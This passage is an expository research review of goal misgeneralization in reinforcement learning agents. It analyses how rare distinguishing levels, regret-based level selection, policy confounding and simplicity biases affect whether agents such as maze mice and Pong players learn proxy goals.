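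They suggest that keys made an attractive proxy because they are a less sparse target than the reward. The agent got no reward for keys during training, so this effect must have been indirect, plausibly through the critic. When chests are plentiful, picking up a key nearly guarantees a reward soon afterwards. The critic's estimate of the remaining return therefore rises as soon as the agent has the key, and PPO reinforces the moves that led to the key even before the agent opens a chest.

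The same rise could distort PPO's updates when keys are plentiful. Suppose the critic's estimate rises by 1 when the agent picks up a key it never uses, and falls back 60 steps later. With the usual settings (γ of 0.999 and λ of 0.95), the later correction has only about 4 percent of its full weight in PPO's advantage estimate for the move that picked up the key. PPO would then reinforce collecting such keys until the critic learned that they were useless.

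### Three keys or ten

Abdel Sadek and colleagues rebuilt the game on their 13-by-13 grid. Ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, and distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests. The mouse can therefore open at most three chests in either kind of level, and the episode ends when it has opened three or after 128 steps. The best possible return is a little under 3 in both, provided walls don't cut off any objects the mouse needs.

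The network receives five grids marking the walls, the mouse, the remaining chests, the remaining keys and the keys the mouse holds. Giving the inventory its own grid should make the network less likely to confuse held keys with keys in the maze, as the earlier agent sometimes did. Training ran for 400 million steps, twice as long as in the cheese mazes, and the bonus for random moves was ten times larger.

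With domain randomization, the mice collected too many keys unless at least about 10 percent of the training levels had plentiful keys. Cheese in the Corner required roughly the same share. We calculate that a mouse trained at a share of 1 percent meets about 31,000 levels with plentiful keys if each level lasts the full 128 steps. That is twice as many disambiguating levels as mice met in Cheese in the Corner at the same share, but still too few to stop them collecting too many keys.

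To check that the mice were pursuing keys, Abdel Sadek and colleagues recorded how many keys each mouse held on average during test episodes. No test level has more than three chests, so a mouse carrying more than three keys has at least one it can't use. The number of keys held rose as return fell, which is consistent with the mice prioritizing keys.

This is a weaker check than the one in the corner maze, where reaching the corner took skill. A mouse picks up keys automatically as it walks over them, so one that wandered without finding a chest would also end up with many keys. The mice did well in ordinary levels, but those have ten chests to run into instead of three. So the number of keys held can't fully distinguish a preference for keys from difficulty finding scarce chests.

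Mice did badly in ordinary levels only when all their training levels were distinguishing ones, with plentiful keys. These mice had never had to look for a scarce key, so they may have lacked the skill. They may instead have learned the reverse proxy of heading for chests and relying on finding keys along the way. The return alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

### Levels that only roughly separate the goals

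In the cheese mazes, you can usually tell from the cheese's position whether a level distinguishes the goals. This is harder to judge in Keys and Chests, because even the best policy sometimes collects several keys in a row. A short detour for a second key delays the next chest but may save more time in reaching later ones. Whether a particular detour is a mistake depends on the distances between all the objects and on the discount factor.

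Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe the proxy as a reward of 1 − η for each key and η for each chest, where η is between 0 and 1. They classify levels by the number of keys and chests rather than working out which levels satisfy the formal definition for this reward, and this can misclassify levels in both directions. If all ten keys lie on the shortest route through the three chests, a mouse that collects every key loses nothing. But in an ordinary level, collecting all three keys first can delay the first chest considerably.

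Multiplying the share of disambiguating levels by the average loss in them gives a proxy's overall average loss only if the proxy loses nothing in ordinary levels. Suppose a mouse in an ordinary level could open chests at steps 15, 30 and 45 by using each key as soon as it gets it. If it collects all three keys first, it opens the chests at steps 35, 40 and 45. We calculate that this lowers its return from 2.914 to 2.885, or about 1 percent. A loss that small in nine levels out of ten could outweigh a somewhat larger loss in the tenth.

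If the mouse instead goes after keys but opens any chest it passes, it loses very little when there are ten chests, since one is usually close by. With only three chests, it passes chests less often, so it loses more. Langosco and colleagues described much the same habit in their agent.

### The price of a detour

How expensive it becomes depends mostly on whether the mouse still has time to open the chests. If it opens them after steps $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$, its return is

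$$\gamma^{s_1-1}+\gamma^{s_2-1}+\gamma^{s_3-1}.$$

With γ at 0.999, a 20-step detour before the first chest reduces the discounted return from every chest by about 2 percent (0.999^20 ≈ 0.98).

We calculated the figures in the table ourselves, for a mouse that could open the chests at steps 20, 40 and 60 but first detours to collect spare keys. The theorem on tolerated loss assumes returns between 0 and 1, so we divide the loss by 3 in the last two columns.

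| Length of detour | Chests open at steps | Return | Loss in the level, scaled | Average loss if 10% of levels are like this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20, 40, 60 | 2.886 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 steps | 40, 60, 80 | 2.828 | 0.019 | 0.002 |
| 60 steps | 80, 100, 120 | 2.717 | 0.056 | 0.006 |
| 80 steps | 100, 120, never | 1.793 | 0.364 | 0.036 |
| 110 steps | None | 0 | 0.962 | 0.096 |

If the mouse opens all three chests, delay alone reduces its return by at most about 12 percent, because a chest opened at step 128 is still worth 0.88. The loss jumps when time runs out before the mouse opens the last chest. Lengthening the detour from 60 to 80 steps makes the loss more than six times as large.

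A mouse that makes the 20-step detour is therefore nearly optimal even in a level that exposes its preference for keys. If training tolerated an average loss of 0.02, the mouse could make this detour in every training level, without any ordinary levels to lower the average. Raising the share of distinguishing levels can't rule out a proxy whose loss in those levels is below what training tolerates.

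Lost time alone may not explain why a share of about 10 percent disambiguating episodes corrected the mice. In Cheese in the Corner, the mice kept running to the corner at a share of 1 percent, although this lowered average return by up to 0.009. The 60-step detour in Keys and Chests lowers average return by less than that, even at a share of 10 percent. If the mice tolerated the same loss in both games, those that lost only time should have kept collecting spare keys.

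The mice may often have failed to open all the chests, which would put their losses closer to those in the lower rows of the table. An agent that spends the rest of an episode chasing the keys in its inventory opens no more chests. Langosco and colleagues found that their agent's return with plentiful keys was much lower than its training return. Delay can hardly explain a large drop at this discount factor, although the comparison also depends on how many chests the agent could open in each kind of level.

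But a competent mouse that collects every key would often have time for the chests too. If the ten keys are about five steps apart along its route, it needs around 50 steps to collect them and has more than 70 left. So the mice may have been worse at finding chests than a perfect key collector, or the longer training may have reduced the loss that PPO left uncorrected. Abdel Sadek and colleagues report returns and keys held, but not when the mice opened each chest. Those times would show how much of the loss came from delay and how much from unopened chests.

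An experimenter could also change how much a detour reduces the return without changing how often distinguishing levels occur. With a discount factor of 0.99, a 20-step detour would reduce the return by 18 percent instead of 2 percent. If the mice then stopped overcollecting at a much lower share of distinguishing levels, that would support the tolerated-loss account. The test would be imperfect, because a lower discount factor also changes what the mouse learns in ordinary levels. Shortening the 128-step limit would also make detours reduce the return more, but only for mice that run out of time.

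Because the proxy lowers return only slightly, the learning signal is also weaker. A 20-step detour lowers the mouse's return by about 0.06, whereas a mouse that waits in the corner can lose 0.98. PPO has to learn from the smaller difference even though returns vary between levels by the reward for a whole chest or more, since the generating program doesn't check that the mouse can reach every key and chest. So even if the proxy is harder to correct in Keys and Chests, that doesn't show whether the cause is a weak signal or a tolerated loss.

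### Regret that the adversary could not see

Whether regret-based training helped in Keys and Chests depended on how the adversary estimated regret. When ACCEL used the best return seen so far in place of the best possible return, the mice did worse than under domain randomization. With that estimator, the adversary also chose levels with plentiful keys no more often than ordinary sampling would have, although it had chosen the distinguishing levels more often in both cheese mazes.

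Abdel Sadek and colleagues attribute this to the scarcity of chests. To get a high return in a level with three chests, the mouse has to find nearly all of them, which it seldom does by chance. The best return found so far therefore stays well below the best possible return, so the estimated regret is too low. The invented figures below show how this can reverse the adversary's ranking.

| Level | Best possible return | Best return so far | Current average | Estimated regret | True regret |
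|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 keys, 3 chests | 2.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| 3 keys, 10 chests | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The mouse loses five times as much in the first level, but the adversary chooses the second. The mouse has never opened more than one chest in the first level, so the adversary treats opening one as the best the mouse can do there.

The best-so-far estimate is also too low in a cheese maze where the mouse has never reached the cheese. The difference between the two environments probably lies in their ordinary levels. A mouse that runs to the corner gets almost the same return every time the cheese is there, so the estimated regret of ordinary cheese mazes is close to zero. A single lucky find in a maze with displaced cheese is then enough to put that maze near the top of the buffer. In Keys and Chests, the return in an ordinary level can vary with how many chests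 the mouse opens before time runs out. Ordinary levels would then have substantial estimated regret, and a partial success in a level with plentiful keys may not be enough to rank that level above them.

Editing can make the error worse, because ACCEL's standard edits can move a key or a chest but never change how many there are. If the adversary mostly replays ordinary levels, the edited copies are also ordinary, and they compete with new levels for places in the buffer. PLR makes no edited copies, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that the biased estimates affected it less.

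Results from the binomial and unrestricted versions of ACCEL support this explanation. In the binomial version, edits could reset the numbers of keys and chests, but these resets produced the plentiful-keys combination only with probability α. With best-so-far estimates, this version did as badly as the standard one. In the unrestricted version, resets produced the two combinations with equal probability, and the buffer filled with distinguishing levels even when the generator produced none.

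That success could have happened without the adversary learning to recognize the mouse's losses. Half of the levels it screened were edited copies, so about a quarter of all the screened levels had plentiful keys even when α was zero. If the adversary had chosen levels at random, the share with plentiful keys in the mouse's training would still have been well over the 10 percent that was enough under domain randomization.

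### Finding the best return exactly

ACCEL with exact regret prevented the failure at every positive share tested, down to 0.001 percent. We estimate that at that share it would screen only about 31 new levels with plentiful keys during all of training. The version that did worse than domain randomization used the same edits, buffer and network, so it did worse because of its inaccurate regret estimates rather than the replay method.

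A level where the mouse lost only 2 percent of its return would rank low even by exact regret, because a mouse that is still learning loses more than that in many ordinary levels. The adversary picked out the levels with plentiful keys, so the mice were probably losing more than that in them by leaving chests unopened, at least for part of training.

Calculating the best return is harder than in a cheese maze, where it depends only on the shortest path to the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues try every useful order in which the mouse could collect three keys and open three chests. With ten keys and three chests, there are 720 ways to choose and order the keys, 6 ways to order the chests, and 5 ways to interleave them so that the mouse always has a key when it reaches a chest. That makes 21,600 sequences, and the same number with three keys and ten chests.

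For each sequence, the program adds up the shortest distances between successive objects and calculates the return from the steps at which the chests open. The mouse may walk over other keys or chests on the way, but this can only open chests earlier than planned, so each calculated return is a lower bound. The highest of these bounds is the best possible return.

The method doesn't scale well. With five keys and ten chests, the same formula gives about 152 million sequences. The method also requires a complete map of the level and the rules of the game. In most environments, a designer would have neither an exact method nor the time to run one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use exact regret as a stand-in for estimators better than those now available.

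They suggest estimating the best return by training a second policy or by using the predictions of a value network, such as the critic. A second policy would help only if it didn't also learn to spend its time collecting spare keys. If it did, its estimate of the best return would be too low in the same levels. A critic trained on ordinary levels would at first overestimate the return in levels with plentiful keys, which would help to expose the loss, but this effect would fade as the critic improved, as with the estimator of Mead and colleagues.

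## Rare exceptions in other games and in language models

Abdel Sadek and colleagues chose the share of distinguishing levels in their games before training, and nothing the mouse did could change it. In some other games, every episode starts in much the same way and the informative exceptions are moments within an episode, so how often an agent meets them depends partly on how it plays.

### Shields after the last monster

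Monster Gridworld, a game by Shah and colleagues, starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters on a 14-by-14 grid. The agent earns 1 for each apple and loses 1 whenever a monster catches it without a shield. If it has a shield, the collision destroys both the monster and the shield. The monsters chase the agent and have a 20 percent chance of moving twice in a turn, so the agent can't outrun them for long. Picking up a shield never earns a reward, and shields are useless once the monsters are gone.

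The intended goal is to collect apples and avoid attacks. The proxy goal is to collect apples and shields. The two lead to different behaviour only after the agent has destroyed the last monster.

Shah and colleagues trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested them all on 200-step episodes. Agents trained on 25-step episodes collected more shields and fewer apples than those trained on 200-step episodes. They didn't always prefer shields to apples, so their behaviour lay between the intended goal and the most extreme form of the proxy. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes. Once the monsters were gone, both groups picked up shields about as often as an agent that moved at random.

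For each episode length, Shah and colleagues trained ten agents for at least 3 billion steps with V-MPO, the algorithm they also used in CoinRun. They discarded the best and worst agents and tested the remaining eight on 100 episodes each.

They write that monsters are "almost always present" in the first 25 steps, but they don't give a frequency. The agent needs five shields and five collisions to clear the grid, which leaves little time in a 25-step episode. In one episode they illustrate, four monsters remain after 14 steps. But 3 billion training steps make 120 million episodes of 25 steps, so if the agent cleared the grid in only one episode in 10,000, it would still have done so 12,000 times. Without a count, we can't tell whether rare exceptions failed to correct the agent or it met hardly any.

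Longer episodes also increase the number of apples an agent loses by following the proxy. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent clears the grid of monsters by step 20 in one 25-step episode out of 50, and then misses one apple because it goes for shields. Its average loss is 0.02 apples per episode. If it instead clears the grid by step 50 in most 200-step episodes and then misses an apple every ten steps, it loses about 15 apples in each of those episodes. Because longer episodes increase both the number of monster-free steps and the loss from the proxy, the comparison can't show whether agents trained on short episodes keep the proxy because they have too few such steps to learn from or because they lose too little by following it.

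In this experiment, the exceptions come only after the agent has learned to go for shields, because it has to get good at destroying monsters before it can see an empty grid. Late exceptions seemed less useful in Cheese in the Corner, where a mouse with a settled policy rarely found the cheese by chance. But agents trained on 100-step episodes also met their first empty grids late, and they learned to stop seeking shields. A plausible reason is that they already knew how to collect apples and only had to learn when to prefer them.

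An experimenter could control the share directly by starting a small fraction of the 25-step episodes without monsters. The agent would then encounter empty grids at a known rate from the beginning of training, and the episode length would stay the same.

### Trees that run out

In another game by Shah and colleagues, Tree Gridworld, the exceptions are rare only until the agent becomes competent. The agent earns 1 for each tree it chops down on a 10-by-10 grid that starts with ten trees. The game never resets. When n trees are left, the probability that a new one appears in a given step is

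$$r=\max\Big(r_{\min},\;r_{\max}\frac{\log(1+n)}{\log(1+n_{\max})}\Big),$$

where $n_{\max}$ is 10, $r_{\max}$ is 0.3 and $r_{\min}$ is one in a million. With eight trees standing, a new one appears about every four steps. With one tree left it takes about 12 steps, and with none left it takes a million. The intended goal is to chop sustainably, and the proxy goal is to chop as fast as possible.

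At first, the agent moves at random and rarely chops anything, so the grid usually has all ten trees. Getting better at chopping always increases its reward at this stage, and the agent almost never sees a grid with few trees, where chopping is a mistake. Shah and colleagues ran 256 copies of the game at once with a single policy. As the agent improved, it cut down every tree in most of the copies, and its reward fell to nearly zero and stayed there for a long time.

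The agent then stopped chopping indiscriminately when only one to three trees were left, and the trees grew back. By the end, it mostly left the trees alone when there were six or fewer and chopped when there were seven or more. Shah and colleagues plot a single run, chosen at random, and report the same pattern with other seeds.

In this game, pursuing the proxy makes the exceptions common. The agent's own chopping produces grids with few trees, where it loses almost all its reward. The training signal is then too strong, and the loss too large, for the proxy to last long. In other runs, Shah and colleagues set $r_{\min}$ to zero, so that no tree could return to an empty grid. The agent still cut down all the trees, and it never recovered because no behaviour could then earn a reward for it to learn from.

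### How a settled policy loses its exceptions

In other environments, the exceptions become rarer as the agent improves. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) calls the mechanism policy confounding. As a policy settles, the agent repeats the same routes. Two things can always occur together on those routes simply because of how the agent behaves, and the network may learn to rely on one as a substitute for the other.

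Their main example is a small maze called the Frozen T-Maze. An episode goes as follows:

1. At the starting square on the left, the agent sees a green or a purple signal. It never sees the signal again, but its network receives a record of its recent observations.
2. The agent walks to the right-hand end, where there is a green goal at the top and a purple goal at the bottom.
3. It earns 1 for reaching the goal that matches the signal and loses 1 for reaching the other. Each step also costs 0.1, so it should take a short route.

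An agent that moves at random has to remember the signal to know which goal to choose. But if it learns to go up immediately after a green signal and down immediately after a purple one, then walk straight to the right, it will be on the upper path only when the signal was green. From the second step on, it can ignore the signal and always choose the correct goal based on its position.

The test maze has a patch of ice in the middle that makes the agent slide between the upper and lower paths. An agent that remembers a green signal can still go to the green goal, but one that relies on its position goes to the purple goal and loses 1 instead of earning 1. The agent could also have walked from one path to the other in the training maze, where the reward would have been correct, but it had stopped doing so.

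Suau and colleagues define the effect with a function Φ that keeps only some of the information in a state. A policy π confounds Φ if, for some state and action,

$$R^{\pi}(\Phi(s_t),a_t)\neq R^{\pi}(\mathrm{do}(\Phi(s_t)),a_t),$$

or if the same inequality holds for predictions of what Φ will contain at the next step. The left side is the reward that follows when the agent arrives by its usual behaviour. On the right, "do" means putting the agent into any state that looks the same under Φ, however it got there. If Φ keeps only the position, arriving at the green goal under the best policy always earns 1. Putting the agent at the green goal could earn 1 or lose 1, depending on the signal.

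They also prove that whenever a policy lets the agent manage with less information than it would need across all possible states, the policy confounds that reduced information. This can happen even when the policy is optimal.

Unlike in the cheese mazes, where a perfect optimizer would have rejected the proxy, an agent in the Frozen T-Maze loses nothing by ignoring the signal if it never strays from its path. The shortcut of relying on position is then optimal even with an optimization threshold of zero. If the agent strays onto the wrong path in a fraction p of episodes, the shortcut lowers its average reward by about 2p. This loss shrinks as the policy settles and the agent strays less often.

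### Learning the signal and then dropping it

Suau and colleagues trained ten agents with PPO and regularly tested them in the maze with and without ice. At first, the return rose in both versions. Once the agents had committed to their routes, it stayed level in the ordinary maze but fell in the icy one.

To check the cause, they gave the network the same record of observations twice, changing only the colour of the signal, and measured how much its choice of move changed. Before training, the colour had almost no effect anywhere in the maze. After 10,000 steps, it had a large effect at the top right, where the agent chooses between the goals. That effect was weaker after 30,000 steps and had disappeared after 100,000, while the colour's effect on the first move grew.

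The agents had therefore learned to use the signal at the point of choice and then stopped using it, so a lack of evidence for the correct behaviour can't explain their failure. The reward doesn't favour forgetting the signal either, so something else must have caused it. Suau and colleagues suggest that the network forgets what mattered under earlier policies because it now trains on many copies of the same few routes.

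Suau and colleagues compared PPO, which learns only from its latest batch of steps, with a deep Q-network (DQN), which learns to estimate the value of each move and trains repeatedly on past steps stored in a buffer. They ran both algorithms in two other small environments. In Key2Door, the agent has to fetch a key at the start of a corridor before opening a door at the end, and in the test it starts near the door without the key. In Diversion, the agent learns to walk along the top row, and the test forces it down to the bottom row.

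| | Frozen T-Maze | Key2Door | Diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Return in the altered version falls once the policy settles | Same | Same |
| DQN that stores 100,000 steps | Return stays at its best | Same | Same |
| DQN that stores 10,000 steps | Return falls | Does worse than with the larger buffer | Does worse than with the larger buffer |
| More randomness during training | Prevents the fall | Doesn't solve the problem | Improves the return |

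The buffer results show that an agent's training data affects whether it forgets the signal, separately from how much reward it loses. The DQN agents stopped making random moves after 20,000 steps, so an agent that stores 10,000 steps has no random moves left in its buffer after step 30,000, while one that stores 100,000 steps still has them much later. Both follow the best route by then, so neither would lose reward in current play by ignoring the signal, yet only the agent with the small buffer forgets it. Although a tolerated loss of reward can't explain this difference, it can be explained by the old exceptions that remain in the larger buffer.

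When Suau and colleagues replaced 20 percent of the PPO agent's moves with random ones, its return in the icy maze no longer fell. The random moves keep the rate of exceptions above a minimum even after the policy has settled. If the agent has four possible moves, about 5 percent of its first moves go in the wrong vertical direction, even if it has learned the best route perfectly. After such a move, it has to remember the signal to reach the right goal. In Key2Door, extra randomness was not enough, probably because the agent always starts near the key, so a few random moves rarely take it to the far end of the corridor without the key.

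These environments are teaching examples, and Suau and colleagues leave open how strong the effect is in realistic ones. They point to earlier studies in which agents relied on a game's timer, on clouds in the background or on memorized sequences of moves. *Breaking Habits* (2025), a follow-up on how an agent's method of evaluating its moves affects such shortcuts, lists five studies with evidence of policy confounding. It distinguishes them from work on imitation learning, where the agent copies recorded behaviour and doesn't help create the misleading correlation.

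Policy confounding could also affect the cheese mice, although nobody has tested this. Once a mouse always runs to the corner, it spends less time in other parts of the maze, and PPO discards the data from its earlier exploration. But the generator keeps supplying mazes with displaced cheese at the same rate, so the mouse still encounters them even if it stops finding the cheese.

### A shortcut is not always a goal

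Suau and colleagues write about habits and don't test whether their agents pursue goals. They contrast their work with that of Langosco and colleagues, who built a misleading coincidence into their training levels. In the Frozen T-Maze, the agent's own routes create the coincidence.

The case for calling the result a proxy goal is strongest in that maze. An agent that slides on the ice and then walks efficiently to the wrong goal seems to be trying to reach whichever goal is on its path. But the same behaviour fits an agent that is trying to reach the correct goal and has lost track of which one that is. The two descriptions differ only in how much of the behaviour they attribute to the agent's goal and how much to the information it uses. A behavioural definition, like Shah and colleagues', could count the case as goal misgeneralization if a little more training restored the agent's use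 of the signal.

Diversion is a poorer example of an agent learning a proxy goal. The agent sees its column and row but has learned to ignore the row, so on the bottom row it acts as though it were still on the top one. That is only a loss of competence unless its moves happen to lead somewhere it could plausibly have been aiming for. These experiments therefore show that exceptions can disappear as a policy settles and that an agent can then lose behaviour it had already learned, but not that it comes to pursue a proxy goal.

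### The opponent's paddle in Pong

The same question arises in the video game Pong, which is a less artificial example. Each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball, and loses the point by missing it. In the Atari version, the computer opponent's paddle follows the ball's height with a small delay, so an agent can tell roughly where the ball is from the position of that paddle.

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) discovered this shortcut in agents built to be easy to inspect. These agents turn the screen into a list of objects and the distances between them, and a decision tree then chooses the move. In Pong, the tree chose moves by the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

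They then made the opponent invisible, though it kept playing. The inspectable agents' scores fell to the level of random play, as did those of the ordinary deep networks they had trained with PPO on the same game. Before the change, the inspectable agents had averaged 17.2 and the deep networks 16.4, compared with 14.6 for a human player and −20.7 for random play. Maps of which pixels affected the deep networks' decisions had not revealed this reliance on the opponent, because they highlighted the ball as well as both paddles.

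Hiding the opponent makes the screen look unfamiliar, which could by itself disrupt a network. Another version avoids this problem by keeping the opponent visible but stopping it after it returns the ball. While the ball travels towards the agent, the program keeps resetting the opponent's paddle to its previous vertical position, so the paddle stays still when the agent needs to know where the ball is going. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), who describe this version in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, report that it also lowers performance.

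*HackAtari* (2024), which introduced a collection of such altered games, describes the Pong case as goal misgeneralization. The evidence that the agent learned a shortcut is clearer than the evidence that it learned a goal, because an agent that plays no better than random when the opponent is invisible isn't capably pursuing anything. The version with the motionless opponent could be better evidence of a goal if the agent skilfully kept its paddle level with the opponent's while the ball went past. Even then, the agent might be using the opponent's paddle as a faulty guide to the ball.

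### How often paddle and ball come apart

Pong would be a case of rare exceptions only if training included a few moments when following the opponent's paddle made the agent miss. Delfosse and colleagues measured a related quantity, the correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle. They let an agent play at random for 100,000 frames, recorded both heights every ten frames, and found a correlation of 99.6 percent.

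Given this correlation, the opponent's height predicts the ball's height with a typical error of about 4 pixels, after correcting for any constant offset and assuming that the ball's height is spread evenly over the 156 pixels the agent's paddle can cover. A paddle is 16 pixels high, so an agent that centred its paddle on the predicted height would usually still hit the ball.

But we can't tell from an average gap how often the gap is large. The same correlation could come from a paddle that always trails the ball by a few pixels, or from one that matches it exactly except for an occasional large error. Only large errors would penalize the shortcut. A random player also produces different rallies from a trained one. The opponent's paddle misses the ball whenever the agent wins a point, so the two are regularly apart in successful play, but the ball is then on the opponent's side and the agent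 doesn't need to return it. The informative exceptions are large gaps while the ball is coming towards the agent. None of these studies reports how often those occur in training, so it hasn't been shown that they are rare in Pong.

The scores suggest that the shortcut does little harm in ordinary games. Delfosse and colleagues trained new agents with the opponent and a few other unneeded details removed from their inputs. These agents averaged 17.5, compared with 17.2 for the agents that could see the opponent, and the scores varied by almost 2 points around each average. If following the opponent's paddle had often led to misses, the agents that couldn't follow it should have done noticeably better.

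The new agents could also play when the opponent was invisible. The reward and the opponent's behaviour were the same as before, so the game gave agents enough signal to learn to follow the ball once they could no longer watch the opponent's paddle. This fits proxy salience. Delfosse and colleagues also note that the ball flickers on the screen, which makes the opponent's paddle more reliable to watch. However, removing a proxy completely is a cruder test than making it slightly less visible, and it requires the designer to know what the proxy is.

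They also tried a different remedy, an extra reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball. A beginner in Pong plays about 2,200 steps for each point it wins, and the extra reward cut this to about 820. The resulting agents did not rely on the opponent. This could mean that a stronger early signal prevents the shortcut, but the extra reward also directly reinforced following the ball, so it changed what the agents had to learn.

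An older study, *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021), changed the opponent instead, in a custom version of Pong. One kind of opponent always followed the ball. The other followed it only when the ball was coming towards the opponent, and otherwise moved up and down at random, so its paddle didn't reliably show where the ball was when the agent had to return a shot. The second opponent was much harder to learn against, and after 10,000 rounds of training the agent still couldn't score more than 15 points. The paper suggests that agents trained against the first opponent generalize poorly because they use its paddle as an additional sign of where the ball is.

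The paddle is almost always informative with one opponent and almost never with the other, and nobody has reported results for opponents between these extremes. An experimenter could make the opponent freeze in 1 percent of its returns during training, then in 10 percent, and measure when the agent starts to follow the ball. Alterations like those of Blüml and colleagues add almost no computing time, so most of it would go to training the agents. The results would be directly comparable with those from the experiments on fixed shares of distinguishing levels.

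### Language models

A single search of preprints from 2025 onwards found no study that trained a language model with reinforcement learning and varied the share of tasks that distinguish a proxy from the intended goal.

The nearest example from Shah and colleagues is a baseline that involves no further training. They prompted Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, with ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as the sum of two unknown numbers. Every example had exactly two unknowns, and the computer asked for each value before giving the answer. The intended goal was to find the answer with as few questions as possible, but the examples fitted equally well with the goal of asking at least one question before answering.

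Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. When there were none, it often asked a pointless question, such as what the value of 6 was, even though the prompt described a system that gives the answer once it knows the values of all the variables. Shah and colleagues tested 100 randomly generated prompts for each number of unknowns, but every example in those prompts had two unknowns. Replacing one example in ten with an expression that had no unknowns would show whether a single exception is enough to stop the pointless questions. However, this would only test how a model responds to a prompt, and the result could be different for a goal learned over thousands of reinforcement learning updates.

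## Whether training settles on simpler policies first

Theorem 1 doesn't explain why training would lead the mouse to always run to the corner rather than follow one of the many other policies that do about as well. Elliott and colleagues suggest one reason is that, with limited data, an idealized learner can prefer a simpler policy to one that earns slightly more reward. They derive this from singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed for models such as neural networks. They extend the theory to reinforcement learning.

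### Measuring the complexity of a policy

A neural network's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Daniel Murfet, one of the study's authors, explains in AXRP's *31* (2024), a podcast interview, that there are always ways to change them without changing what the network does. Some policies allow more of these changes than others. If a policy needs precise values for many parameters, only a small region of the parameter space produces it.

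The local learning coefficient, λ, measures how fast that region shrinks as one demands more precision. (The PPO setting with the same letter is unrelated.) Take all the parameter settings near the policy's own whose regret is higher by less than a small amount t, and call their volume V(t). As t approaches zero, the volume shrinks roughly as

$$V(t)\propto t^{\lambda}.$$

Suppose regret depends on one parameter, x, and grows as x². Regret stays below t = 0.01 while x is between −0.1 and 0.1, and below t = 0.0001 while x is between −0.01 and 0.01. Making t 100 times smaller makes the range 10 times smaller, so λ is 1/2. If regret grows as x⁴ instead, the same change in t makes the range only about 3.2 times smaller, so λ is 1/4. Each additional parameter with a quadratic effect on regret adds another 1/2 to λ, and a parameter with no effect adds nothing. Roughly, a policy has a high λ if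 a network has to get many things right to carry it out.

A policy that is simple in this sense need not be short to describe. Murfet notes in a forum comment that Bayesian learning favours short descriptions in regular statistical models, and that neural networks are not regular. "Go to the cheese" is as short as "go to the corner", but a network may need to get more parameters right for one than for the other.

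### Regret against complexity

A Bayesian learner doesn't commit to one policy. It spreads weight over all possible parameter settings and shifts the weight as data come in. This distribution of weight is called the posterior. Usually, the weight of a setting depends on how well it predicts the data. Elliott and colleagues make it depend on regret, so that after n episodes the weight of a setting w is proportional to

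$$e^{-nG_n(w)}\,\varphi(w),$$

where $G_n(w)$ is the average regret estimated from those episodes and φ is the weight before any data. They call the result a generalized posterior.

The total weight near a policy then depends both on how good the policy is and on how many nearby settings are almost as good. The free energy is the negative logarithm of this total, so a lower free energy means more weight. For large n, Elliott and colleagues prove that it is approximately

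$$F_n\approx n\,G_n+\lambda\log n.$$

The first term grows in proportion to the number of episodes, but the second grows only with the logarithm of that number. A simple policy with some regret can therefore have more weight at first, until a more complex policy with less regret overtakes it.

To apply this to rare levels, suppose that a proxy policy loses L in each distinguishing level and nothing elsewhere, so its average regret is αL. The intended-goal policy has no regret, but its λ is higher by Δλ. It overtakes the proxy policy once

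$$n\,\alpha L>\Delta\lambda\,\log n.$$

The table is an illustration with invented values. L is 0.7, as in the earlier example of what a proxy costs on average.

| Share α | Average regret αL | Complexity difference Δλ | Episodes before the intended goal wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.07 | 20 | 2,200 |
| 1% | 0.007 | 20 | 29,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.0007 | 20 | 366,000 |
| 1% | 0.007 | 40 | 63,000 |

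The learner needs a little more than ten times as many episodes if the distinguishing levels are ten times rarer, and a little more than twice as many if the complexity difference doubles.

This trade-off involves both rarity and salience. Rarer disambiguating episodes lower αL, and a proxy that the network learns easily would plausibly have a larger complexity advantage. More training helps in either case.

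The trade-off also ranks the policies within a tolerated loss. After n episodes, the learner favors a policy that is simpler by Δλ as long as its average regret is at most Δλ log n / n. At 29,000 episodes, this limit is about 0.007 for a policy that is simpler by 20, and half that for one that is simpler by 10. The optimization threshold ε then varies between policies, which could help explain why no single value seemed to fit both CoinRun and the cheese mazes. A mouse that runs to the corner only when the cheese is there, and otherwise stands still, loses at least as much as one that always runs to the corner. It would have less weight unless it were also simpler, which seems unlikely.

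Elliott and colleagues say that goal misgeneralization is arguably an example of this trade-off. In their view, a suboptimal policy may work in a qualitatively different way from the optimal one, and the learner may prefer it because it is simpler. They contrast this with the common assumption that a suboptimal policy is an unfinished version of the optimal one.

### Three stages in an open grid

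Elliott and colleagues tested whether real training follows this pattern, using their version of Cheese in the Corner without inner walls. The mouse and the cheese can be on any two of 121 open squares, which gives only 14,520 possible situations, so a computer can calculate a policy's regret exactly. They used the same network as Abdel Sadek and colleagues, but without the critic. Each run lasted 5 billion steps, with 9,600 copies of the game in every update.

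Elliott and colleagues placed the cheese at random in 40, 50, 60 or 70 percent of episodes, used discount factors of 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99, and trained about 25 mice for each of the twelve combinations. They then estimated λ for the 25 mice trained with random placement in 60 percent of episodes and a discount factor of 0.98. They chose this combination because it gave the most runs with two clear transitions.

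| Stage | What the mouse does | Estimated λ |
|---|---|---|
| First | Moves up or left with equal probability, whatever it sees | 30 ± 6 |
| Second | Takes a shortest path to the top left corner, through the cheese if possible | 126 ± 46 |
| Third | Takes a shortest path to the cheese, wherever it is | 328 ± 85 |

Of the 25 mice, 23 went through all three stages. Regret stayed roughly level within each stage. At each transition, regret dropped sharply and the estimate of λ rose sharply. Elliott and colleagues call this pattern "opposing staircases".

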